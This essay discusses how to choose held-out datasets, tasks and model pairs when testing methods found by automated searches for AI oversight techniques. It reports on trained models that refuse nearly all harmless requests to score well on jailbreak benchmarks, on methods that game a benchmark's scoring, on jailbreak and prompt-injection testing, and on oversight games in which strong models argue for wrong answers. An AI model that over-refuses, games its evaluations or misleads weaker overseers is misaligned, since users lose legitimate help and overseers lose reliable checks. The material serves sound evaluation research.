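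Rotation makes better use of a small pool of settings. The team leaves out one part of the pool, runs the entire search on the rest, tests the winner on the part left out, then repeats this with another part. The compute required depends on what the team leaves out each time.

| Design | Searches | Settings left for each search and its selection step | Settings tested per search |
|---|---|---|---|
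| Fixed division, testing only where both are new | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Crossed grid | 1 | 12 | 9 unfamiliar, 6 familiar |
| Leave out one model pair at a time | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| Leave out one dataset at a time | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| Leave out one dataset and one pair together | 24 | 15 | 1 |

Leaving out one setting at a time would also take 24 searches, but it would be a poor test because the search would still use the test setting's dataset with the three other pairs and its pair with the five other datasets. To make both the dataset and the pair new, the team has to remove those eight settings from the search as well, which leaves the 15 settings in the last row.

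Whether 24 searches are affordable depends on how much training each candidate needs. In the August 2026 study, each search took at most 240 agent-hours. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, before GPUs, so one search would cost at most about $960 and 24 would cost at most about $23,000. But those agents trained one model per candidate. In weak-to-strong work, every candidate needs a new student in every search setting, so a search over 15 settings could need 15 times as much training per candidate.

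With rotation, each search will probably return a different method, so the average score measures how well the search procedure's winners tend to do in a new setting. It doesn't directly test any one method that people might adopt. Rotation is the better design if a team wants to claim that its agents find methods that transfer, but a single search followed by a wide test gives more direct evidence if the team wants to recommend a particular method.

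A rotation is valid only if each search starts from scratch. Agents must not be able to read the forum posts, code or literature notes from earlier searches, because those searches used the dataset that is now meant to be new. It is harder to remove what the researchers have learned. If they patch the environment after seeing agents exploit one dataset, as Wen and colleagues did, they bring that knowledge to every later search.

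### The August 2026 study as a three-tier design

Chen and colleagues ran a separate search for each of ten faults, including giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). They divided the benchmarks between search, selection and test.

The search tier had three to five benchmarks per fault. For jailbreaks, these covered harmful requests disguised with a string of characters optimised to break the model, a role-play persona, or rewording. Agents knew each benchmark's name and the model's starting score on it, but never saw the test examples.

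Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark per fault out of the search. After the search, they chose whichever of the leaderboard's top three methods did best on this held-out benchmark, which they point out makes it a validation set for that choice. They also report the held-out score of the leaderboard's top method, which is a fair test because held-out scores had no part in ranking the leaderboard. The top method beat a model with no training against the fault on all ten faults. If each comparison were a coin flip, that would happen about once in a thousand times, but beating such a model is a modest standard.

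The final tier was Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models. An auditor model invents a scenario meant to bring out the fault and talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Petri is the cleanest test in the main experiments because Chen and colleagues selected nothing on its scores. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length. Chen and colleagues also ran the methods on larger models.

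Petri conversations look nothing like most benchmark questions, so a method that had only learned the benchmarks' format would probably have failed. But each audit targeted the behaviour that the benchmarks for its fault measure, and Chen and colleagues also required the held-out benchmark to probe the same mechanism as the search benchmarks. They treat lying under pressure and lying because a user asked for a lie as separate mechanisms, for example, so the results give little evidence about whether a method that fixes one would also fix the other.

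The held-out benchmarks also varied in how much they differed from the search data. For eight of the faults, the benchmark was a different dataset from those in the search. For prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the task was also new, because the model had to use tools. For power seeking, however, the search and the held-out test used different games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures. For privacy, the held-out set was the part of PrivaCI-Bench about European data protection law, and the search used other parts. Chen and colleagues split a benchmark like this when they couldn't find a separate one. The power-seeking and privacy results are closer to a test on held-out items, since a method that exploited how the benchmark scores answers could pass both the search and the test.

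During the search, agents could submit only methods that kept the model's general abilities. The evaluator checked this with the same 700 questions each time, covering general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. A method failed if its score on any of the three was clearly below the untrained model's. With so few questions, the check would miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The reported method lowered the instruction-following score on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Because the search used these questions to select methods, anyone testing a frozen method should measure its side effects again on fresh questions.

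Whether a benchmark is used for search, selection or test depends on the run. In separate experiments, Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in larger models, with Petri scoring every attempt. On a 72-billion-parameter model, the average rating fell from 6.54 to 4.30. That rating is a search score because the agents were optimising it, even though Petri provides the test in the main experiments.

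### How many settings the search should use

Settings are scarce, but searching on only one can produce a method that doesn't work on others. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, and the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the team hadn't used, the same method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap, meaning it made the model slightly worse on one and hardly changed it on the other.

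A larger version of the experiment used jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. On its own team's benchmark, the typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap for HarmBench, 24.2% for JailbreakBench and 79.2% for StrongREJECT. On benchmarks the team hadn't used, each team's winning method did better than the untrained model on one and worse on two, and its average change was within 0.03 of zero.

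Searching on one benchmark also increased the incentive to make a model refuse nearly everything, which can earn a high score on a jailbreak benchmark. The evaluator therefore rejected any method that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, a model complied with 6% of harmless requests, below the required minimum of 58%.

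The prompt-injection result comes from one run, and the jailbreak experiment had no comparison team that optimised all three benchmarks. Still, methods from the main searches, which used several benchmarks, improved results on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible in the search, partly because they found it hard to foresee which single benchmark would produce methods that generalise.

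How a search combines its scores affects how much the extra settings help. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, and set it to zero if any score was zero or negative. The prompt-injection winner's scores of 0.709, −0.119 and 0.020 average 0.20, but a search over all three benchmarks would have given the method zero under this rule. The geometric mean protects less well against gaming. In the earlier example, the method that games one of the three testbeds has a geometric mean of 0.63, which still beats the honest method's 0.5.

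The rule can also become too strict as the number of settings grows. In the runs on ten behaviours at once, the untrained model already scored close to safe on many of them, leaving little room to improve, and a single behaviour that didn't improve would have reduced the total to zero. Chen and colleagues instead took the geometric mean of the behaviours that improved and multiplied it by the share of behaviours that improved. A method that improved only one of the ten could score at most a tenth of that gain.

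In weak-to-strong work, each setting needs its own student, so searching in more settings means trying fewer methods. With the same computing budget, a team could try 150 methods in one setting or 50 in three. If the quality of methods followed a bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.65 standard deviations above average and the best of 50 about 2.25. This is only a rough guide, because real searches build on earlier results, but it suggests that trying fewer methods does less harm than searching in only one setting. For a team with six datasets, a sensible starting split seems to be three for search, one for selection and two for testing.

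There is also some evidence that the final gains in search score bring little benefit. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit four methods at different leaderboard ranks, with 100 conversations of three turns each. They considered only methods that passed the capability check and had a positive score.

| Petri rating (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
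|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the small difference between the winner and the method near the middle is within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the method near the middle improved by 6.2 points, and the winner improved by 0.4 points more. The method at the bottom had a positive search score, but training with it on deception made the model significantly worse than no training.

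Chen and colleagues present this as an open question because they audited only four methods on each of two faults. The benchmarks may be unable to induce further improvement, models this small may already be near their limit, or the gains may continue at a steady but slower rate that the audit was too small to detect.

A search for activation functions, the small formulas applied inside a neural network, is a clearer case of overfitting late in a search. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best. The scorer tested each formula on artificial data from outside the training range. In a typical run, the formulas with the best balance between score and transfer appeared partway through. Later formulas scored extremely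 well by exploiting statistics of the artificial data.

Of the four new formulas studied most closely, the one with the best search score didn't generalise well to any new dataset. Its search error was 0.030, against 0.093 for the standard formula the search started from. The formula with the worst search score of the four, 0.069, appeared to do best overall on four standard datasets.

Both studies suggest choosing finalists from different heights on the leaderboard instead of taking only the top three. Methods from lower down may also be simpler, since Chen and colleagues found that, for every fault, methods became more complex during a run. Choosing among more finalists inflates the winner's score slightly more. With a standard deviation of 0.05 again, the best of six equally good methods would score about 0.06 too high on the selection settings, compared with 0.04 for the best of three.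 The test run corrects for the inflation in either case.

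## Choosing which datasets and task types to hold out

The choice of which settings to hold out matters because some differ from the search settings only in their examples, while others require the supervisor to do a different kind of work. A method can pass one kind of test and fail the other, so a score means little to readers who don't know how the held-out setting differed.

### How far a test is from the search

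The table lists five changes, roughly from smallest to largest, for a search that used pairs of chat replies from one collection.

| What is new | Example | What a pass shows | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Prompts on unseen topics from the same collection | The method hasn't fitted particular examples | Quirks of the collection, such as longer replies usually winning |
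| Dataset | Chat pairs that another team collected | The method doesn't depend on one team's choices | Quirks that most chat collections share, which may include the length bias |
| Format | A verdict on a single reply or a very long conversation | The method doesn't need two short replies side by side | Reliance on what the student already knows about everyday subjects |
| Subject | Pairs of replies to questions about law or chemistry | The student doesn't need to know the original subject | Reliance on the format, such as an even split between the two answers |
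| Task type | Finding bugs in code | The idea works for another kind of judgement | Anything that all the team's datasets have in common |

A new task type doesn't necessarily bring a new builder or format. Wen and colleagues' mathematics and code testbeds were a new task type after chat preference, but the same team had built both task types in the same format. It helps to record who built each held-out setting, what its answers look like, what subject it covers and where the candidate answers came from. The strictest test changes all four.

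Even the smallest change between training and test data can expose a weakness if the team splits the dataset by difficulty. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, using correct answers, and tested them on puzzles of every level. Each puzzle had a difficulty rating based on how human players had done on it. Across all the test puzzles, the trained models did better than the same models without this training. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about the same or slightly worse, which an average over the whole dataset would have hidden.

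### The best method depends on the task type

The 2023 weak-to-strong paper by Burns and colleagues is still one of the clearest demonstrations that a method's success depends on the task type. The researchers tested three types. For the language tasks, they turned 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer. The other two tasks were writing the best move for a given chess position and predicting chat preferences. All the supervisors and students came from the GPT-4 family.

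| Task type | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Best method in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | Training through intermediate-sized models |
| Chat preference | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra unsupervised training on the conversations |

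A search that used only the language datasets would probably have returned the confidence loss, and one that used only chess would have returned a different method. Both the ranking of methods and the size of the gains changed with the task type. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code.

The confidence loss also shows how a method can depend on a task's format without anyone noticing. It turns the student's predictions into a firm yes or no, and Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that half of each batch counted as yes. This made sense because they had balanced the datasets. They say this balancing step is practical only when there are few possible answers, and a chess position can have dozens of legal moves. They report gains from the confidence loss on the language datasets, not on chess.

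The balancing step made little difference on most language datasets but helped significantly in a few settings. Related losses that pushed the student towards confident predictions gave negative results when one answer was much more common than the other, or when the researchers left out the balancing. If only 2% of code samples contain sabotage, a fixed half-and-half cut-off would wrongly flag at least 48 of every 100 samples. Burns and colleagues note that on unbalanced data the cut-off should come from the supervisor's predictions. They tuned their methods on eight of the language datasets and held out most of the others, but every held-out dataset was also balanced, so holding out new subjects in the same format couldn't have exposed this problem.

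The training recipe also varied with the task type. On the language datasets, students trained for two passes and could stop early, based on the weak labels. They trained for five passes on chess and one on chat preference, without early stopping on either. A method that fixes the number of passes at two may therefore fail on a new task type only because that number is wrong for it, so evaluators should state in the retuning allowance whether it may change.

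Later work has added harder formats. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a weak-to-strong method that learns when to trust the supervisor, and evaluates it on mathematics and chess puzzles. Like Burns and colleagues (2023), it has the model write a chess move, but the two papers present the board differently. Burns and colleagues gave the model the list of moves that led to the position, which is how chess games appeared in GPT-4's pretraining data. *Trust Functions* lists each piece and its square. The move list may be much easier for a student trained on thousands of game records, so two papers that report results on chess puzzles may be testing different things.

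The newer paper also tries three ways of sampling the model's answer and reports the best accuracy for each model. This is reasonable for comparing models, since each gets the same treatment. In a held-out test, though, it would be cleaner to choose the sampling rule on the selection settings and use it once.

### Debate and consultancy across nine tasks

The performance of oversight methods that help a judge, instead of training a student, also depends on the task. In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. In consultancy, a single strong model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

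*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine question-answering tasks, using 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

The tasks fell into three types. In the extractive tasks, the debaters could read and quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. In the closed tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge and the debaters had the same information, so the judge's only disadvantage was being less capable. The multimodal task added images, which everyone could see.

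Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline when the consultant is wrong half the time. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a more demanding test. On the extractive tasks, debate did better than a judge that hadn't seen the article, but not better than one that had. On the other tasks, when the judge was weaker than the debaters but not too weak, debate had a small advantage or none.

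Most earlier debate experiments with language models had used a single extractive dataset, QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. The results on the closed tasks suggest that much of the benefit of debate on QuALITY came from passing hidden information to weak judges, so testing on that dataset alone would not be enough to show that debate helps them in general. The number of turns, the number of candidate arguments and the judge's prompting had little effect, so a team with a limited budget would learn more from adding a task type than from trying more variations of the protocol.

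GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, offers an easy way to tell these explanations apart because the study uses two versions of it. In one version, only the debaters can read an article that explains the answer, and in the other there is no article. A method that works only on the version with the article is probably just good at passing on information. A team could make similar pairs from other datasets by hiding a document from the supervisor in one version.

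The roles in a protocol can matter as much as the questions. When the consultant chose its own answer, the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong answers. In the corresponding version of debate, where one debater chose its answer and the other argued against it, the judge was much better at spotting wrong choices but did slightly worse when the choice was right.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday use of AI resembles consultancy, since a person usually has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. In all the experiments it summarizes, with both human and model judges, consultancy was less accurate than debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. With human judges, many of the mistakes came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. This suggests holding out at least one task where a strong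 model argues persuasively for wrong answers, because a method exposed only to honest mistakes may not handle such arguments.

### A search for uncertainty methods

Automated searches have shown the same dependence on task type. Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, had language models write short programs that estimate how unsure another model is about a statement. A high estimate is a sign that the statement may be false. The search started from Sequence Probability, a simple method that uses the probability the model assigns to the whole statement. Most runs lasted 500 rounds, in which the language models proposed new programs and the search scored each one on how well it separated true claims from false ones in a single dataset, PopQA.

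Seleznyov and colleagues then tested the best programs on PopQA's test split and eight other datasets of factual claims. These programs significantly outperformed Sequence Probability on six of the nine datasets and tied with it on one. Because the search used only PopQA, this is reasonable evidence that the programs didn't depend on that dataset's peculiarities.

The programs did worse on selective prediction, where a method ranks a model's answers so that a system can hold back the doubtful ones. The answers included summaries, translations and worked mathematics. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 100 a perfect one, Sequence Probability averaged 54.4. Of the 13 claim-checking programs, one scored 54.5, two tied with Sequence Probability and ten scored lower, the worst at 50.4. When Seleznyov and colleagues ran new searches on examples of selective prediction, the best new program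 scored 54.6, the same as the best hand-written method.

Several of the claim-checking programs rely on word position. One gives more weight to the later words in a claim, and another checks whether the model's probabilities fall towards the end. They scored 52.5 and 50.4 on selective prediction. A likely reason is that a short factual claim often ends with the fact in question, as in "The capital of Australia is Sydney", whereas a summary may contain an error anywhere. The claims averaged only about 10 to 25 tokens (words or parts of words), so adding more claim datasets would not have revealed the problem.

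Answer length alone can't explain the failure, because the programs that Claude models wrote did slightly better than Sequence Probability on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with the longest answers in the benchmark. Those programs combined many more features than the position-based programs, which a different language model wrote, and may have depended less on any one feature.

### A search for activation probes

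In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The probe flags prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that ask for help with cyberattacks. It can err by missing such a prompt or by flagging a harmless one.

The search started from an existing design, the attention probe, and generated about 2,500 variations in one run. It trained each on short prompts and scored it by the largest of several weighted error rates, so a design couldn't make up for one weakness by doing well elsewhere. False alarms on ordinary prompts had the highest weight, 200, compared with 4 for missed attacks.

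The paper's main text and appendix differ on what went into the score. According to the main text, the score left out jailbreaks and false alarms on long prompts. According to the appendix, it included false alarms on long prompts, with a weight of 40, and the search used some long-prompt data that the rest of the paper reserves for testing. In both accounts, attacks in long prompts helped guide the search, but jailbreaks didn't. After the search, the researchers retrained the chosen designs on their final training data and compared them on the test sets.

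| Test data | Did this kind of data guide the search? | Starting design | Found design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in short prompts, share missed | Yes | 9.98% | 9.74% |
| Attacks in long prompts, share missed | Yes | 87.88% | 4.76% |
| Harmless long prompts, share flagged | Accounts differ | 0.0% | 1.72% |
| Attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, share missed | No | 2.40% | 11.28% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, share missed | No | 43.39% | 27.61% |

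The large improvement on long prompts is useful, but long prompts weren't a held-out format for this search. The jailbreaks were held out, and the results on them are mixed. Both kinds of jailbreak started from the same short attacks, so only the presentation changed, yet the found design missed far fewer of the stories and far more of the known jailbreaks. Testing on only one kind would have made the search look either successful in new formats or harmful.

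The overall weighted error fell from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the one found by the search. The best versions of the researchers' hand-written designs had errors between 2.50% and 2.64%, and none differed from the found design by a statistically significant amount. An earlier design from the same search had an overall error of 2.87% but missed 42.28% of the known jailbreaks, which is a reason to look at each held-out setting separately.

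Kramár and colleagues also retrained the designs on public datasets about subjects such as truthfulness, ethics and news, using a different model, Gemma 2 9B. The found design and the design the search started from both had a median score of 0.983, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a simple logistic regression scored 0.951. The researchers take the found design's strong results as a sign that using long-prompt data in the search hadn't contaminated their findings much, but the tie doesn't show whether the improvements from the search carry over. The search had mainly fixed a weakness on very long prompts, and these datasets probably contained few of them. A test like this should compare the found method with the method the search started from, as well as with a weak baseline.

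For similar searches, they recommend tracking measurements that the search isn't optimising. They ran a small search, checked its results on the held-out measurements, fixed the environment and then ran a larger search. This is a good way to debug a search, though any measurement that guides the fixes counts as selection data.

### Choosing tasks by the signals a method relies on

In each of these failures, the method relied on a signal that was missing or weak in the new setting. A useful rule is therefore to list the signals a method relies on and, for each one, hold out a task where that signal is weak.

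| Signal | Method that relies on it | Possible held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| The student's accuracy before any training | EM Posterior, from the April 2026 search | One where the untrained student does little better than chance, as may happen in code verification |
| The supervisor's confidence | The two-phase recipe from the same search | One where the supervisor is as confident in its wrong labels as in its right ones |
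| Consistency when two replies swap places | The last stage of that search's method that scored 0.93 | One with a single item to judge |
| An even split between answers | The confidence loss with a fixed half-and-half cut-off | One where 2% or 5% of cases are positive |
| The position of words | Some of the uncertainty programs | One with long answers, where errors can occur anywhere |
| Information hidden from the judge | Debate | One where the judge and the debaters see the same material |

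A signal may help only when the accuracy of the supervisor's labels is within a certain range. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. The two-phase recipe uses the same signal, though less strictly, so it would be worth testing on a task where the supervisor is right about 80% of the time.

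A method may fail on some kinds of supervisor mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that large student models were surprisingly bad at copying the errors of small models, which partly explains why weak-to-strong training works. They warn that a future model may find human errors much easier to copy, because it will have learned from human writing. A team can test for this without a new dataset by replacing the supervisor with one whose mistakes follow a simple rule, such as approving every answer longer than 200 words. In Burns and colleagues' initial experiments with artificial errors, weak-to-strong training worked less well when the errors were easy to copy, but the confidence loss could still help.

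Familiarity from pretraining is harder to remove, because language models have probably seen material related to most public datasets. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by using image models. AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised simple classifiers built on DINO models, which were trained on images without labels. The PGR was 0.58 with one DINO model and 0.42 with a stronger one. These results suggest that plain weak-to-strong training doesn't depend entirely on the student having seen the task before.

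A team has to reserve its test tasks before the search, when it doesn't yet know which method will win. It can first choose tasks based on the signals that existing methods use, most of which are in the table. Once the finalists are frozen, someone reads their code and lists the signals they use. If no held-out task is weak in one of those signals, the team adds such a task before it runs any test.

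A held-out task should usually have only one or two weak signals. If the supervisor is barely better than guessing, its confidence is uninformative, and the student has never seen anything similar, then no method is likely to do well, and the test won't separate good methods from bad ones.

A method that fails on one of these tasks may still be useful on others. EM Posterior, for example, might be a good choice when the student already knows the task, and the test would have shown when not to use it. But this only helps if people can tell in advance whether the signal is strong. Measuring that requires gold labels for most signals, and real uses of an oversight method may not have any.

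### Tasks that nobody can check

Every held-out task in this section has gold labels because scoring requires them. This is a serious limitation if people can't reliably check much of alignment research, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues. One example is judging whether an argument for a model's safety is sound.

Adding more checkable tasks doesn't solve this problem, because they are all tasks for which someone could write an answer key. That is usually possible because the questions are narrow and the answers are short or easy to verify. A method could do well on 50 such tasks because of these features and still fail on a safety argument, where the flaw may be something the argument leaves out. Moving from chat to code changes the subject considerably, but the checkable tasks still tend to have these features.

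Tasks with checkable answers can still rule methods out. If a method can't tell good code from bad when there are tests to expose the mistakes, there is little reason to trust it with safety arguments.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a search returns 100 methods, and 10 of them would work on the uncheckable tasks that people care about. On a set of held-out tasks, 9 of those 10 pass, and so do 18 of the other 90. A third of the 27 methods that pass would work, compared with a tenth of all the methods before the test. Only one of the 73 that fail would work. In this example, the test is better at ruling methods out than at confirming that they work.

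A second round of similar tasks might add little. The 18 bad methods that survived may have passed because of something the checkable tasks share, in which case most of them would pass again. The next round should look more like the uncheckable work. Good candidates include tasks that experts can answer reliably only slowly and at great expense, even if there are just a few dozen examples. Tasks where a strong model argues for a wrong answer are also good candidates, if the experimenter has the answer key but the supervisor can't see the evidence against the model's answer.

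## Choosing which model families, sizes and capability gaps to hold out

A method can pass on every held-out task and still depend on the particular models used in the search. For example, the transfer test by Wen and colleagues used one pair of Qwen models throughout. Testing on a different pair can expose this dependence, but the new pair usually differs in model family, sizes and capability gap at the same time, so if the method fails, it is unclear which change caused the failure.

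### Family, size and gap

A model family is one developer's line of models, which share an architecture, a tokenizer and much of their training data. An oversight method can depend on any of these.

Differences in architecture can make a method fail for reasons unrelated to its idea. Chen and colleagues reproduce a human researcher's method for reducing deception in Gemma 2, which includes a precaution about faster versions of the code that runs the model. These versions skip Gemma 2's limit on the size of some internal values, which corrupts training. A team that moved a method from Qwen to Gemma 2 without knowing this might wrongly conclude that the idea doesn't transfer.

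The tokenizer matters for methods that read the probability of a single token. EM Posterior, for example, compares the student's probabilities for two short answers. Some tokenizers have one token for "A" and another for "A" after a space, and reading the wrong one could make a confident student look undecided. The training data affects what the student knows and which mistakes it makes.

Size is the number of parameters, and the capability gap is the difference in ability between supervisor and student on the task at hand. They tend to change together because the easiest way to widen a gap is to pick a bigger student. A team can vary family, size and gap separately by choosing its pairs carefully:

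- To change only the family, use a pair from another developer whose scores on the task match those of the original pair.
- To change only the size, make both models larger, so that the gap stays about the same.
- To change only the gap, use checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers saved partway through pretraining. A late checkpoint is more capable than an early one but has the same architecture, tokenizer and number of parameters.

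*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used hundreds of checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. By contrast, EleutherAI's rerun of the confidence loss changed both the model family and the capability gap, so either could explain its modest gains.

### Measuring the gap on the task

The simplest measure of the capability gap is the ceiling minus the supervisor's score, and a team needs both numbers to compute PGR anyway. Parameter counts are a poor substitute. Wen and colleagues' student had about eight times as many parameters as its supervisor, but it came from a later generation of Qwen, so the ratio understates how much the models differ. The same pair can also have a wide gap on one task and almost none on another.

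General measures of ability have a similar problem. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight as a game between players of unequal ability, rated on the Elo scale. Under the standard Elo formula, a player 400 points behind can expect to win about 9% of the time. Each model has a general rating and a separate rating for the oversight game, which rises linearly with the general rating, but only between two plateaus. Models on the lower plateau can't play competently, and more general ability doesn't improve the play of models on the upper one.

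Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the game rating equals the general rating between 1000 and 1600 and stays flat outside that range. An overseer rated 1100 who faces a model rated 1500 is 400 points behind in the game and wins about 9% of the time. An overseer rated 1500 who faces a model rated 1900 is also 400 points behind in general rating, but the model's game rating is only 1600, so the overseer is 100 points behind in the game and wins about 36% of the time. A team that matched these two pairs by general ability would treat them as equally hard, when the second is much easier for the overseer.

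Differences in accuracy are also hard to compare between tasks. A rise from 60% to 80% halves the errors, whereas a rise from 78% to 98% cuts them by a factor of eleven. It's therefore best to report the supervisor's score and the ceiling as well as the difference between them.

### A grid of supervisors and students

Suppose a team has two model families, A and B. After training on gold labels, family A's models with 0.5, 2, 8 and 30 billion parameters score 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 on the task, respectively. Family B's models reach the same scores with 1, 3, 12 and 40 billion parameters. The team could assign the pairs as follows, with the student in brackets.

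| Supervisor | Gap of 0.10 | Gap of 0.20 | Gap of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5B, with an A student | Search (A 2B) | Selection (A 8B) | Test: gap (A 30B) |
| A 8B, with an A student | Test: size (A 30B) | No larger A model | No larger A model |
| B 1B, with a B student | Test: family (B 3B) | Optional (B 12B) | Test: family and gap (B 40B) |
| A 0.5B, with a B student | Test: mixed pair (B 3B) | Optional (B 12B) | Test: mixed pair and gap (B 40B) |

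The cells are most informative when compared in pairs that differ in one respect. The size test and the gap test both use A 30B as the student but have different supervisors. If the method does well under the 8B supervisor and badly under the 0.5B one, the student's size isn't the cause. The family test and the mixed-pair test both use B 3B as the student and have the same gap, so a difference in their results must come from the supervisor's family.

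The size test isn't fully held out because its supervisor, A 8B, was also the student in the selection cell. A 8B was used there to choose among a few finalists but wasn't used in the search, so its influence should be small.

Each cell needs results on several datasets, and the test datasets should also be new, as in the earlier crossed grid. The gaps won't line up as neatly on real tasks because they vary by task, so the team has to measure them for every dataset. A pair in the right-hand column on one dataset may belong in the middle column on another.

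The search in this grid uses only one model family, which may be a weakness. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on one benchmark often failed on others, and searching on one family could similarly produce methods that fail on other families. A team with three families could search on two and keep the third for testing.

### Why the widest gap belongs in the test

When people use an oversight method on models more capable than themselves, the capability gap will probably be wider than any they have tested, so the test should include wider gaps than those used in the search.

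Suppose a search uses capability gaps of 0.10 and 0.30. Almost any method that does well at both will also do well in a test at 0.20. A method that fails once the gap reaches 0.35 would pass that test, and only a test at around 0.40 could catch the failure. Passing at 0.40 shows that the method works slightly beyond the range used in the search, but not that it works at 0.60.

Averaging PGR over capability gaps can hide how a method's performance changes as the gap widens. A method with PGRs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 at gaps of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 averages 0.6. Another method that scores 0.55 at all three gaps has a lower average, but is the better choice at the widest gap and probably at wider ones.

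*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* fitted its model to four games and studied nested oversight, where a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then oversees the next. At a general gap of 400 Elo points, success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they fell further for stronger systems. These rates don't rank the methods, because winning means something different in each game, but they suggest that good results at a narrow gap are weak evidence of good results at a wide one.

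Widening the capability gap with a smaller supervisor can have the opposite effect from widening it with a larger student. Burns and colleagues varied both models within the GPT-4 family, over seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. On the language datasets, performance gap recovered (PGR) fell with a smaller supervisor and rose with a larger student. On chess puzzles, both changes lowered PGR. On chat preferences, PGR was low at all sizes.

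In real use, human supervisors stay about as capable as they are now while the students improve, which is a reason to hold out the strongest student instead of the weakest supervisor. Burns and colleagues held out GPT-4, the student in the confidence loss's best-known result. This makes the result more convincing, although GPT-4 came from the same family as the other models.

The best method also changed with the gap. The confidence loss helped mainly at wide gaps, as did training through intermediate models on chess. With plain training on chess, the students' accuracy levelled off as the gap widened, but with two intermediate models between supervisor and student it kept rising. Burns and colleagues suggest that this method did little on the other tasks because chess was the only one where plain training got worse as the gap widened. A search at narrow gaps would probably have rejected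 both methods.

If a method needs intermediate models to run as designed, anyone testing it at a wide capability gap should state in the retuning allowance whether it may use them, and which ones. Any test-set model used this way is no longer unseen.

Wide gaps also change how long a student should train. On chat preferences, Burns and colleagues found that accuracy usually kept improving throughout training when the gap was narrow, but often rose and then dropped when it was wide, presumably because the student picked up the supervisor's mistakes. A search at a narrow gap could therefore choose a training length that is too long for a wide one. If the method includes a stopping rule based on weak labels, the team can test that rule along with the rest of the method.

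When the capability gap is wide, a PGR above 0 can be misleading because a very weak supervisor is easy to beat. On chess, some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. Suppose the supervisor scores 0.20, the student scores 0.40 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after, and the ceiling is 0.80. PGR is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17, even though training made the student worse. Reporting the student's score before fine-tuning alongside PGR makes the drop visible.

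The widest useful gap is one where the supervisor is weak but still clearly better than guessing.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two supervisor-student pairs with the same capability gap can differ greatly in how many of the supervisor's errors the student can correct. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right and a student could get 85 right if trained on gold labels. If the student's 15 errors are all among the 30 questions the supervisor gets wrong, the student can correct 15 of the supervisor's answers, and the two models together know 85 answers. If the student's errors are all on questions the supervisor gets right, the student can correct all 30, and the two models together know all 100 answers.

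*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures the similarity of two models with CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which is based on how much their mistakes overlap. The study found that complementary knowledge, where each model knows things the other doesn't, plays a crucial part in weak-to-strong gains, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

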